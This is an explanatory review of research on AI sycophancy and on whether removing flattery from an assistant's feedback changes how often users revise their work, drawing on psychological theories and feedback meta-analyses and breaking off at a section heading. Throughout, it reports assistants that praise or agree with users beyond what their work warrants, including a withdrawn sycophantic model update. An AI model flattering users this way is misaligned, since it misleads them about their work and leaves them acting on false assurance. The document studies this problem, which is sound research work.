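# Does removing flattery from AI feedback reduce whether users act on it?

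## What counts as flattery, and what counts as acting on feedback

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, validate or praise its users more than the facts or their work warrant. It is common in chat assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88.7% of 106 surveyed experts agreed that the main cause of sycophancy is training on human preferences, which rewards the answers people like. Developers treat sycophancy as a fault. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after acknowledging that the model had become sycophantic.

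Flattery is the part of sycophancy in which an assistant praises a person or their work more than the work warrants. The practical objection to removing it is that people ask assistants to comment on essays, code and plans, and if unflattering comments put them off, they may make fewer changes than they would after a kinder reply. Whether they do depends on what the developer removes and on what counts as uptake, the usual word for acting on feedback.

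### One cover letter, five replies

Suppose a graduate applies for a job organising events at a museum and asks an assistant to comment on her cover letter. She begins with where she saw the advertisement, describes herself as a hard-working team player and repeats her CV for two paragraphs, but writes nothing about the museum. The best thing in the letter is in the third paragraph, where she mentions that she once ran an open day for 300 visitors and came in under budget.

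| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Flattering | "This is a superb letter. You come across as warm and professional, and any museum would be lucky to have you. It's ready to send." |
| Honest, with warranted praise | "It isn't ready to send yet. The open day is a strong example, with a number and a result, but it comes late, and you don't mention the museum. You could start with the open day and add two sentences on why you want to work there." |
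| Honest and neutral | "It isn't ready to send yet. The open day comes late, and you don't mention the museum. You could start with the open day and add two sentences on why you want to work there." |
| Blunt | "This is a weak letter. You hid the open day and couldn't be bothered to mention the museum. You could start with the open day and add two sentences on why you want to work there." |
| Commanding | "Do not send this. Start with the open day. Add two sentences on why you want to work there." |

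Only the flattering reply approves the letter. The other four reject it and recommend the same two fixes. Researchers use "valence" to mean whether the judgement of the work is positive, neutral or negative, and "tone" to mean the wording, apart from that judgement. The neutral and blunt replies have much the same valence but very different tones.

A developer who wants to remove the flattery from the first reply could make any of four changes. Dropping the praise deletes "superb" and the remark about the museum being lucky, but leaves "It's ready to send", which contains no compliment and is still wrong. Correcting the inflated verdict changes "ready" to "not ready". Making the wording less warm may leave the verdict unchanged. Adding criticism tells the applicant that the open day comes too late and the museum is missing. Without that criticism, even a corrected verdict gives the applicant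 nothing to work on. A developer can also remove too much. The neutral reply omits the remark about the open day, which was warranted praise, meaning a positive evaluation that matches the quality of the work and what one could expect of the person. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes Writor, a writing assistant whose designers tried to avoid flattery without losing warranted praise by making praise specific and tying it to the critique.

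An experiment on one of these changes does not settle the others. If applicants revise as much after the blunt reply as after the neutral one, we learn about the effect of wording, but not whether "not ready" produces more revision than "ready". Published experiments differ in which changes they separate. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave its sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants identical instructions on tone, so that they differed only in how they treated the user's views. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, changed agreement and manner together, and acknowledge that they cannot tell which one their participants reacted to.

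In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite Reddit comments that told people they had behaved badly. The rewrites acknowledged the other person's view, hedged, and stressed common ground, and 97.9% of them kept the original verdict. Standard measures of social sycophancy still scored them as markedly more sycophantic than the originals, so a developer who trains a model against such a score could end up making its wording less receptive without changing its verdicts. But when the researchers simply told two models to be more receptive, the models' verdicts also shifted towards the user.

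### Praise, agreement, validation and politeness

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments on personal advice, defines sycophancy as "excessive agreement or flattery", which combines two behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) separates them. It defines praise as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products, whereas agreement means adopting the user's position. An assistant can tell the applicant that she writes beautifully but is wrong to think the letter finished, or it can agree that the letter is finished without complimenting her. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, researchers found that they could turn sycophantic praise up or down inside the models independently of sycophantic agreement.

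Emotional validation, such as "I understand why applications make you anxious", accepts a feeling without evaluating the letter. Politeness is a matter of tone, such as "thank you for sharing this" or "you could" in place of "do", and doesn't evaluate the letter either. An assistant could also accompany its criticism by saying that museums expect a great deal of these letters and that it is confident the applicant can meet the standard. Psychologists call this wise feedback, and it doesn't have to include any praise for the letter itself.

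Vennemeyer and colleagues further divide praise by whether it targets the person ("You are a gifted writer"), the process ("you thought this through carefully") or the outcome ("the open day is a strong example"). On their account, how much praise is warranted depends on the quality of the contribution and the ability expected of the contributor. So a compliment that suits a school-leaver's first cover letter may be flattery if the letter is a recruitment manager's.

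Experts disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, making it one of the clearer cases. Person-directed behaviours that work through tone, reassurance or the omission of unwelcome comments averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Many of these experts would therefore be unsure whether to call an assistant sycophantic if it never gushes but also never tells the applicant about the missing museum, although it fails her in the same way as the flattering one. In the studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), users also distinguished between an assistant's excitement, which they linked with good qualities, and its obsequiousness, which they linked with none.

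### From feedback to result

In the definition that education researchers cite most, feedback is information from an agent (a teacher, a peer, a book, one's own experience) about aspects of one's performance or understanding. The definition comes from the psychologists John Hattie and Helen Timperley. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) adopt it in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* and add Hattie's more recent point that learners use feedback only if they hear it, understand it, can act on it, and judge the improvement worth the effort, time and emotional risk. Decades earlier, the workplace research review *Consequences of individual feedback on behavior in organizations* (1979) described a similar sequence, distinguishing how people perceive feedback, whether they accept it, and whether they are willing to respond. Combining these accounts and extending them at both ends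 gives a sequence of seven steps, each with its own measure.

| Step | In the example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Seek it | The applicant asks for comments | Share of people who request or open feedback |
| Read it | She reads and understands them | Time spent reading; tests of understanding |
| Believe it | She accepts that the letter isn't ready | Ratings of agreement, usefulness or trust |
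| Intend to act | She means to rewrite it | Stated intention |
| Act | She moves the open day and writes about the museum | Suggestions carried out; words or passages changed |
| Improve | The new letter is better | A grade from a judge who doesn't know which reply she got |
| Come back | She brings the next letter | Repeat use |

People drop out at every step of acting on feedback, and many never begin, so a measure taken at one step is a poor substitute for a measure of the next. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), a large study of students, found that very few took up AI feedback when they had to ask for it. Uptake was 14 percentage points higher when the comments appeared automatically, and 26 points higher when they were part of the revision workflow.

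Wu and Schunn, in *From feedback to revisions* (2020), studied comments that 185 American high school students received from classmates on their essays. Writers were more likely to carry out a comment if they understood it and if they agreed with it. An earlier, smaller study by Nelson and Schunn had found this only for understanding. Ratings of usefulness predict revision less well. Wu and Schunn describe a study that found no significant link between the two, and the researchers suggested that students rate compliments as useful even though a compliment asks for no change. By that measure, the flattering reply to the cover letter could score higher even if it led to no revisions.

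People also intend to act on feedback more often than they do. The machine-learning conference ICLR sent reviewers AI-written suggestions for improving the reviews they had just submitted. In a survey of 51 of these reviewers for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 78.4% said they had intended to revise and 56.9% said they had done so. Both figures are self-reported. A stricter measure compares the documents. For *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), a study of trainee teachers who revised a learning goal, researchers divided the number of suggestions carried out by the number of errors the feedback had recognised. This makes feedback that finds two errors comparable with feedback that finds ten, but no rate can be calculated for a flattering reply that finds none.

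The worry about honest feedback mostly concerns the middle and end of the chain. Criticism can produce self-threat, the sense that feedback endangers one's view of oneself as able and good, and the applicant may protect that view by deciding that the assistant is wrong. A commanding reply may add reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to limit their freedom to choose. She may also stop asking for feedback. Researchers call it feedback aversion when people avoid feedback or its source, or leave feedback unopened, because it may be unpleasant. Lui and Andrade, in *The Next Black Box of Formative Assessment* (2022), count ignoring feedback as a response, alongside revising and seeking help, and quote students who reacted to comments with panic, shock or anger.

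Flattery may also discourage users from making changes they need. The applicant who reads that her letter is superb and ready has no reason to change it, and acting on that reply means sending a weak letter. Diluted flattery, such as praise that a reviewer attaches to a criticism, may do some of the same harm. Wu and Schunn suggest that such praise may spare the writer's self-esteem and so make her more willing to implement the point, or it may lead her to take the problem less seriously. In their data, such praise was associated with more agreement that the problem existed.

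Both worries could be justified. The applicant might return to a flattering assistant with ten more letters and improve none of them, whereas honest comments might lead her to improve one letter and then stop using the assistant. The flattering assistant would look better in a study that counts only return visits, but worse in one that grades only the current letter.

### Three things to know about the experiments

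A randomised experiment assigns replies by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, and any later difference larger than chance would explain comes from the replies. In Wu and Schunn's study, classmates chose when to add praise. Those who did may have differed in other ways, such as picking easier faults, and a correlation cannot rule that out.

An effect size expresses how big a difference is. The usual one, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

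d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.2, a randomly chosen member of the higher group scores above a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 56% of the time, and with a d of 0.8, about 71%. If the groups didn't differ, it would be 50%. A d can also compare an average with a fixed point. Chen and colleagues' reviewers averaged 4.59 on a seven-point scale for having considered a revision, which is 0.59 above the neutral midpoint of 4. Dividing 0.59 by the standard deviation of 1.60 gives a d of 0.37.

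Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 198 people to get comments on two emails from one of four versions of the same AI model. These included an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic version, and a baseline with no such instruction. People added an average of 14.65 words after the objective version's comments, 8.88 after the baseline's and 6.69 after the mildly sycophantic version's. Only the difference between the objective and mildly sycophantic versions was statistically significant. Neither final quality, which another AI model graded from 0 to 5, nor the number of exchanges differed significantly, but this doesn't prove that there was no difference. Everyone also had to ask for feedback at least twice, so the number of exchanges is weak evidence of who would have come back by choice. In a companion study with 200 other people, who discussed policy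 questions, the objective version scored lower than every other version on respect and satisfaction.

The estimated difference in quality between the objective version and the baseline was 0.027 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data) from −0.126 to 0.179. The interval excludes a difference of half a point, the smallest step on the grader's scale, but its upper end is more than half of the 0.296 points that the average email gained between first and final draft. A result is evidence of no effect only if the interval lies entirely within differences too small to matter, and researchers should decide how small that is before they see the data.

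## Theories of why praise might help or hinder action

Participants in Naveed and Fain's experiment added more words to their emails after comments from the objective assistant than after comments from the mildly sycophantic one, but the experiment can't show why. Psychologists developed several possible explanations long before chat assistants existed, mostly with teachers, managers and health campaigns in mind. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when praise is removed.

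### Attention to the task or to the self

Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a review of experiments in which feedback had often made performance worse. They tried to explain both the successes and the failures by what people attend to after they receive feedback.

In Kluger and DeNisi's theory, people compare feedback with a standard and try to close any gap between the two. People hold many standards at once, which Kluger and DeNisi arrange in a hierarchy. The lowest standards concern the details of the task, such as which sentence should open the cover letter. The middle ones concern the task as a whole, such as whether the letter will win an interview. The highest concern the self, such as whether the applicant is the sort of person employers want. Attention is limited, so only the gaps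 a person attends to affect what she does. Her attention is usually near the middle of the hierarchy, and feedback can move it up or down.

Kluger and DeNisi's results suggest that feedback helps less as people's attention moves from the task towards themselves. An applicant who is wondering whether employers like her has less attention for the third paragraph of her letter. She can also ease doubts about herself without changing the letter, for instance by turning to something she knows she does well.

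On this theory, the flattering and blunt replies to the cover letter have the same fault, because "Any museum would be lucky to have you" and "couldn't be bothered to mention the museum" are both about the applicant. Praise for the open day as an example, with a number and a result, is about a paragraph. Research on praise offers some support for this view. *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (Henderlong and Lepper, 2002) cites an experiment in which praise made people self-conscious enough to distract them from what they were doing. A later review, *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (Corpus and Good, 2020), compares "You are good at math" with "You did a good job in math". The first attributes the result to a lasting trait, which raises the stakes of the next attempt and can make children defensive or helpless when they fail.

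Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary. They tested it by comparing groups of studies within their own review, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns where people direct their attention. They also found that the pattern depended on features of the task that they could not yet explain.

If the theory is right, users should revise somewhat more when an assistant stops complimenting them, because they will think more about the draft. The gain depends on what replaces the compliments. Harsh remarks about the users would turn their attention back to themselves, and a reply without comments on the draft would give them nothing useful to focus on.

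### Criticism as a threat

Self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988, leads to a less optimistic prediction. It concerns how people respond to threats to their self-image. Sherman and Cohen (2006) explain in *The Psychology of Self-Defense* that people find bad news harder to accept when it concerns something central to their identity.

People can respond to bad news by accepting it and changing what they do. They can also dismiss, deny or avoid it, which protects their self-image but keeps them from learning from it. Sherman and Cohen mention students who fail at a subject and then decide that it doesn't matter much to them. The applicant might likewise decide that nobody reads cover letters anyway.

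Steele's theory suggests a way around this defence. He argued that people protect an overall sense of worth, so support from one part of life can make up for damage in another. Someone who has just been thinking about her friendships, music or religion depends less on a cover letter for her sense of worth, and can read the comments as information about the letter.

Cohen, Aronson and Steele tested the idea on supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Each participant read an invented research article that attacked their own view. Some had first written about an important personal value unrelated to the death penalty, describing three or four occasions when it had made them feel good about themselves. These participants found the article more persuasive than the others did. Sherman and Cohen infer from designs like this one that if affirming an unrelated value weakens people's resistance,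 the resistance was at least partly self-protection. By this reasoning, a writer who rejects a comment because it is mistaken should still reject it after affirmation. However, the capital punishment study measured opinions, and participants were not asked to revise a draft.

Flattery such as "This is a superb letter" is not an affirmation in Steele's sense, because it concerns the thing being criticised and contradicts the criticism. Flattery removes the threat by withholding criticism, whereas an affirmation leaves the criticism in place and makes it easier to accept. However, *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (2009) refers to several studies in which affirmation backfired under conditions that the theory specifies, in some cases making people less open-minded. Wise feedback also leaves the criticism in place, but it works by changing what the criticism implies about the critic's opinion of the writer.

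So if an assistant replaces flattery with criticism, users should believe its comments less and therefore act on fewer of them. The drop should be largest among people whose self-image depends most on their work, and smaller if something else affirms that self-image first. Deleting a word like "superb" without adding criticism gives users little to defend themselves against.

### Commands and politeness

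People can resist a message even when it contains no criticism. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* explains that, in the theory the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people resist to win back a freedom they feel is threatened. The applicant assumes she may open her letter however she likes, and "Start with the open day" threatens that freedom. She feels irritated, and the simplest way to get her choice back is to leave the opening alone. A compliment before the command doesn't give her any more choice, so on Brehm's account it shouldn't help much.

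Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, from the study of language, describes how speakers try to prevent such reactions. Brown and Levinson assume that everyone has two kinds of "face" to protect: positive face, the wish for other people's approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. Criticism threatens positive face, while commands and advice threaten negative face. How serious a threat is depends on three things:

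W = D + P + R

In Brown and Levinson's formula, W = D + P + R, W is the weight of the threat to a person's public self-image, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the culture regards the act as an imposition. When W is low, people speak bluntly. As it rises, they add compliments and signs of fellowship, which Brown and Levinson call positive politeness, and then hedges and options such as "you could", which they call negative politeness. At higher levels they only hint, and finally they say nothing. The formula describes how speakers choose their words, so predicting whether hearers comply requires another theory, such as Brehm's theory of reactance.

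In these terms, flattery is positive politeness that the facts don't support, and "you could" is negative politeness. A developer can remove the flattery and keep "you could", since the AI can offer the applicant a choice about her opening without calling the letter superb. Hints are a poor substitute for either. "Some applicants like to mention the museum" threatens nobody's face, but the applicant may not notice that it is about her.

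Research on requests suggests that reminding people they are free to refuse increases compliance more than polite wording does. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), an experiment on how chatbots word their corrections, describes an earlier study by Carpenter and Pascual that compared direct requests, polite requests, and direct requests followed by such a reminder. People found the last kind the least threatening and complied with it most. Politeness can also have drawbacks. In another study the paper describes, people found polite exercise robots friendly but sometimes disingenuous, while impolite ones made them feel more competitive and exercise harder.

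Praise can put pressure on people. Corpus and Good give the example "If you keep that up, you'll be a math superstar!", which compliments a child but also demands more of the same. They report that such controlling praise tends to reduce children's intrinsic motivation, their wish to do something for its own sake. They also report that primary school pupils in one interview study were frustrated by overly directive feedback but wanted praise that pointed to strategies they could use again.

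Reactance theory predicts that removing flattery won't change how often users act on feedback, as long as the assistant still leaves decisions to them. Users should act on feedback less often only if training against flattery also makes the model more commanding. They might act on it slightly more often if the removed compliments were of the superstar kind.

### The gap that drives effort

Several theories of motivation share the assumption that people work when their performance falls short of a standard and ease off when it doesn't, much as a thermostat turns the heating on and off. In its simplest form:

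gap = standard − perceived performance

Suppose the applicant wants a letter that rates 8 out of 10, and hers rates 5. If "superb" and "ready to send" convince her that it is already an 8, the gap is zero and she sends it. If she learns that it is a 5, the gap is 3 and she has a reason to keep working. Flattery changes only the perceived performance in the formula. By the same reasoning, an assistant that removes "superb" but keeps "ready to send" still reduces the gap to zero.

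A gap between a person's performance and her goal leads to effort only when she cares about closing it and thinks she can. Otherwise she can lower the goal or give up. Fishbach, Eyal and Finkelstein (2010), in *How Positive and Negative Feedback Motivate Goal Pursuit*, account for this by distinguishing commitment from progress. Commitment is the sense that a goal is worth having and within reach, and positive feedback motivates people when they take it as a sign of commitment. Progress is how fast they are approaching the goal, and negative feedback motivates them when they take it as a sign that they are too slow. This fits an earlier study of charity donations by Koo and Fishbach, in which people with no commitment to the charity gave more after reading that it had raised $5,000 so far, and committed people gave more after reading that it still needed $5,000.

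Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, reasoned that novices would mostly wonder about their commitment and experts about their progress. They first asked 87 students in beginning and advanced French classes to rate from 1 to 7 how much they would like two kinds of instructor. Beginners were keener than advanced students on an instructor who emphasised what students did well (4.96 against 4.25). Advanced students were somewhat keener than beginners on one who emphasised mistakes and how to fix them (5.45 against 4.92), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Beginners liked the two instructors about equally, so they weren't avoiding criticism.

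In a second study, 81 students listed things they did to help the environment and chose whether a consultant should tell them about their effective or their ineffective actions. The researchers treated students who frequently attended environmental groups as experts. Of these, 92% chose to hear about their ineffective actions, compared with 74% of the other students. Two weeks later, the researchers assigned the feedback at random, regardless of the students' choices. Some students read that their recycling saved materials and energy, while others read that it was ineffective and that they could sort items more carefully. All of them then said how much of a $25 lottery prize they would give to Greenpeace if they won.

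| | Average pledge after positive feedback | Average pledge after negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | $8.31 | $1.24 |
| Experts | $2.92 | $8.53 |

Averaged over all participants, the effects of positive and negative feedback did not differ significantly. An experiment on flattery that mixes beginners with experienced users could also find no average effect, even if the two groups respond strongly in opposite directions.

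People who join environmental groups differ from other students in more than expertise, so the researchers next randomly assigned women to conditions that tried to make them feel like either regulars or beginners at getting manicures. They asked all the women how often they had manicures but varied the answer choices. One set ran from "less than twice a month" to "once a week", which made most women feel like beginners. The other ran from "less than once every 2 years" to "more than once every 2 years", which made the same habits look like those of a regular. All of the women who felt like regulars chose to hear how they could improve their nail care, compared with 74% of those who felt like beginners. In a separate group of 53 women, those who felt like regulars would pay $19.77 for a manicure after negative feedback and $11.67 after positive feedback. Those who felt like beginners would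 pay $12.47 after negative feedback and $17.47 after positive feedback.

These studies support the idea that the same comment can motivate one person and discourage another, but the situations they tested differ from revising a draft. The environmental feedback suggested sorting the recycling, but the researchers measured a pledge to Greenpeace, which reflects enthusiasm for the cause and doesn't show whether anyone sorted their recycling. The feedback was also mild. Finkelstein and Fishbach deliberately studied constructive comments and specify that positive feedback should not be needlessly flattering, so their study gives a reason to keep praise that beginners have earned, but no particular reason to flatter them.

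The simple gap theory predicts that everyone will revise more once an assistant stops telling them that weak work is finished. Fishbach's version predicts more revision from experienced users, but beginners may revise less if the assistant gives an honest assessment without indicating that the goal is within reach.

### Praise as information

Finkelstein and Fishbach also considered a rival explanation for their results, that people respond to whichever feedback is most informative. A beginner at the piano plays many wrong notes, so she learns more from hearing that she got a passage right, while a professional learns more from hearing about a wrong note. Finkelstein and Fishbach objected that people judge professionals by a harder standard, such as expressiveness, so criticism need not be rarer for them. Even if the explanation fails for pianists, it fits an AI assistant that praises nearly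 everything, because such praise gives users little information.

Henderlong and Lepper argue that praise has to seem sincere to have any other effect, since a compliment that a child dismisses can't build the child's confidence. They suggest that gushing or very general praise sounds insincere because sweeping judgements are easy to refute. For example, a child who is called an angel may remember stealing cookies. They acknowledge that much of this is speculation, since few researchers had tested sincerity directly. They also cite evidence that even adults have trouble recognising insincere flattery directed at them.

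Probability theory makes the point precise. Suppose that half of a user's drafts are good and half are bad, and that she can't tell which is which. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a draft is good after an assistant has called it "great":

P(good | "great") = P("great" | good) × P(good) / [P("great" | good) × P(good) + P("great" | bad) × P(bad)]

Here P("great" | bad) is the share of bad drafts that the assistant calls great, and the other terms work the same way. If the assistant says "great" to 99% of good drafts and 95% of bad ones, the probability that a praised draft is good is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.475), or about 51%. The user started at 50%, so she has learned almost nothing from the compliment. If the assistant says "great" to 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, the probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Counting 100 good and 100 bad drafts gives the same results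 and also shows what happens when the assistant doesn't say "great".

| | Flattering assistant | Selective assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts it calls "great" | 194 (99 good, 95 bad) | 110 (90 good, 20 bad) |
| Chance that such a draft is good | 51% | 82% |
| Drafts it doesn't call "great" | 6 (1 good, 5 bad) | 90 (10 good, 80 bad) |
| Chance that such a draft is good | 17% | 11% |

Whether removing flattery leads to more or fewer revisions depends on how freely the user believes the assistant gives praise. Suppose she sends a draft if she thinks it at least 75% likely to be good, and otherwise revises it. If she knows how freely the flattering assistant praises, its praise never raises her estimate to 75%, so she revises all 200 drafts, including the 100 good ones. If she mistakes it for the selective assistant, she sends 194 drafts, 95 of them bad, and revises only 6. If she uses the selective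 assistant and knows how freely it praises, she sends 110 and revises 90, of which 80 needed it. Removing the flattery therefore raises the number of revisions from 6 to 90 for a trusting user and lowers it from 200 to 90 for a sceptical one. The sceptic loses little or nothing by revising less, because she stops reworking 90 good drafts, though she also sends 20 bad ones.

The sceptic would also need time to adjust. If she has learned to ignore "great", she will at first ignore it from the improved assistant too. The word regains its meaning only as she sees the assistant withhold it, so a one-session experiment could miss the change.

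An assistant that never praises anything is no more informative than one that always does, since either way the user stays at 50%. Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure of excessive praise misses this problem. It subtracts the praise a contribution warrants from the praise the model gives and counts any negative result as zero, so a model can get a perfect score by never giving praise. Their results also suggest that users may need to discount praise more on some subjects than on others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its responses to moral reasoning and in 0.3% of its responses to chemistry questions.

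People can also infer from praise what the speaker expected of them. In an experiment by Meyer and colleagues, two people took an ability test and then solved a task correctly. Two "teachers" working for the experimenter praised one of them warmly and gave the other no further comment. The praised learners typically concluded that they had done badly on the test, presumably because only low expectations could have made their success so remarkable. Henderlong and Lepper doubt that this set-up is common in real life, because it needs two people with identical results who hear each other's feedback. Users of an assistant usually see only their own feedback, but an engineer who hears "Great work!" for a simple sum might still infer that little was expected of her.

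Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that the accuracy of praise matters. Corpus and Good describe a study in which children who thought their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance had lower achievement and more depression. Henderlong and Lepper mention research on expert human tutors in which the least effective tutors praised most effusively. Both findings are correlations, and a tutor may well praise effusively because the pupil is struggling.

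Real users, however, don't reason like ideal Bayesians. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite studies in which praise from computers improved people's mood and their opinion of the machine even when they recognised the praise as insincere, and others in which people mostly didn't suspect an AI system of praising them for strategic reasons. These findings suggest that users discount an assistant's flattery less than they should, which would make the trusting user the more common case. If so, reducing flattery should lead users to revise more, with most of the increase in drafts that need it.

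### Where the theories conflict

More than one of these mechanisms can operate on the same reply, so a null result may mean that two cancelled out. The theories differ most about experienced users. A professional writer's work is a large part of her identity, so she should resist criticism of it if self-affirmation theory is right, but be motivated by it if Fishbach's account is right. The theories also differ on what would help. Reminding users of an unrelated value before they read criticism should increase revision if they are protecting their self-image. If the problem is that feedback draws attention to the self, the same reminder should have no effect or reduce revision.

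| Theory | Prediction when flattery goes | Main conflict | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback intervention | More revision, if the comments are about the draft | Self-affirmation: less revision if criticism replaces the praise | Affirm an unrelated value before identical criticism, and count changes to the draft |
| Self-threat and self-affirmation | Less revision, above all where the work is central to the user's identity | Commitment and progress: experts revise more | Give beginners and experts the same criticism |
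| Reactance and politeness | No change, unless the wording becomes more commanding | Simple gap: the verdict matters, whatever the wording | Vary verdict and commands independently |
| Simple gap | More revision from everyone, if the verdict changes too | Commitment and progress: beginners may revise less | Compare beginners' revisions after an honest verdict and after "ready to send" |
| Commitment and progress | More revision from experts, perhaps less from beginners | Self-affirmation: praise for the work itself isn't what helps | Give beginners earned praise or an unrelated affirmation before the same criticism |
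| Praise as information | More revision from trusting users, less from sceptical ones | Simple gap: more revision from both | Tell some users how often the assistant praises bad drafts |

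## What meta-analyses of feedback find

Researchers have tested feedback hundreds of times in schools, workplaces and laboratories, and several teams have combined the results in meta-analyses. In a meta-analysis, researchers put every study's result on a common scale, usually d, and take an average in which larger studies count for more, because chance affects them less:

average effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

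If a study with a weight of 90 finds a d of 0.1 and another with a weight of 10 finds 0.6, the weighted average is 0.15, whereas a simple average would be 0.35. A fixed-effect model sets the weights as if every study were estimating the same true effect. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between studies, which makes the weights more equal and usually widens the confidence interval. Feedback experiments range from handstands to university essays, so the random-effects assumption is more realistic, and results that appear only under a fixed-effect model deserve less trust.

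A moderator is a feature that goes with larger or smaller effects, such as whether the feedback contained praise. Researchers usually look for moderators by grouping studies and comparing the groups' average effects. Most moderator results are correlations because, even if every study assigned its participants at random, nobody randomly assigned which studies would include praise.

### When feedback lowers performance

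Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 review, the source of their theory about attention, combined 607 effects from 131 reports, with more than 12,000 participants. Each effect was the difference in performance between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but it made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons.

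The two psychologists then looked for features that separated helpful from harmful feedback. The figures are average effects on performance, compared with no feedback.

| Feature of the feedback | Average d where present or high | Average d where absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Discouragement | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| The correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |

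Praise and threats to self-esteem were both associated with near-zero effects on performance. This fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory, but they developed it to explain these same experiments. Whether feedback was positive or negative made no significant difference to performance. Telling someone honestly that their work isn't ready should therefore not be harmful merely because it is bad news, although discouraging messages were associated with worse performance.

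The feedback with praise and the feedback without it came from different experiments and may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 0.09 and 0.34 doesn't show that deleting praise improves performance by a quarter of a standard deviation. For example, a teacher who says "well done" may say nothing else. The low average would then reflect the missing corrections, and removing the praise would leave the pupil with no feedback at all.

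The task may matter too. Kluger and DeNisi's average effect was 0.03 for very complex tasks and 0.55 for simple ones. Suppose that praise does nothing, but that 80% of the experiments with praise use complex tasks, compared with 20% of those without. The averages would then be:

with praise: 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.13

without praise: 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.45

Praise has no effect in this invented case, yet it looks more harmful than it did in the real data. Kluger and DeNisi's result is good evidence that adding praise doesn't reliably make feedback work better, but much weaker evidence that praise does harm.

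### Information, reward and punishment

Hattie and Timperley, whose definition of feedback is the standard one in education, sort feedback into four levels according to what it is about. Comments on the applicant's cover letter could be at any of them:

| Level | What the feedback is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is right or complete | "You don't mention the museum." |
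| Process | The strategy behind the work | "List what the museum needs before you choose which experience to open with." |
| Self-regulation | How the person monitors her own work | "Before you send a letter, check whether it could go to any employer." |
| Self | The person | "You're a gifted writer." |

They concluded that feedback about the self, which is often praise, was the least effective. Praise for the open day would count as feedback about the task.

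Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) rechecked the evidence study by study in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combining 994 effects from 435 educational studies with about 61,000 participants. After they removed 35 extreme values, the average effect was 0.48, a little above Kluger and DeNisi's 0.41, which Wisniewski and colleagues quote as 0.38. Before they removed any values, 17% of the effects were negative. The most extreme values came from an older meta-analysis of music as a reward, in which one effect was 11.98, implausibly large for a classroom intervention.

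Wisniewski and colleagues divided feedback by how much information it contained, with rewards and punishments containing the least. Corrective feedback marked an answer right or wrong and gave the correct one. Their "high-information feedback" also included help with self-regulation, such as how to monitor one's attention or motivation.

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
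|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

The intervals for corrective and high-information feedback are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Research design could still explain part of it. Studies that only compared students before and after feedback averaged 0.63, while studies with a control group averaged 0.42, and the high-information studies may have used the weaker before-and-after design more often. Wisniewski and colleagues also classified the studies from their abstracts and could sort only about a third of the effects by type of feedback. The average of 0.99 for high-information feedback is probably higher than any new system would achieve, but its ranking above corrective feedback agrees with Kluger and DeNisi's finding that feedback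 helped more when it included the correct solution.

The reward and punishment category is weak evidence about praise itself, because it mixes pleasant and unpleasant consequences. A compliment, a prize and a penalty could all fall into it. None of them shows a student how to do better, and neither does "This is a superb letter."

Feedback at work seems to change performance less than these averages suggest. *Does Performance Improve Following Multisource Feedback?* (Smither, London and Reilly, 2005) combined 24 studies that followed employees over time after they received 360-degree feedback, which consists of ratings from their managers, colleagues and subordinates. Ratings from managers and from subordinates rose by an average of 0.15, and ratings from colleagues by 0.05. Even these small gains may partly reflect experience in the job, because a comparison over time can't separate its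 effect from that of feedback.

Smither and colleagues argued that people improve more when feedback shows a need to change, when they accept that need and think change is feasible, and when they react well to the feedback. Flattery may improve their reaction, but it hides the need to change.

### What praise does for motivation

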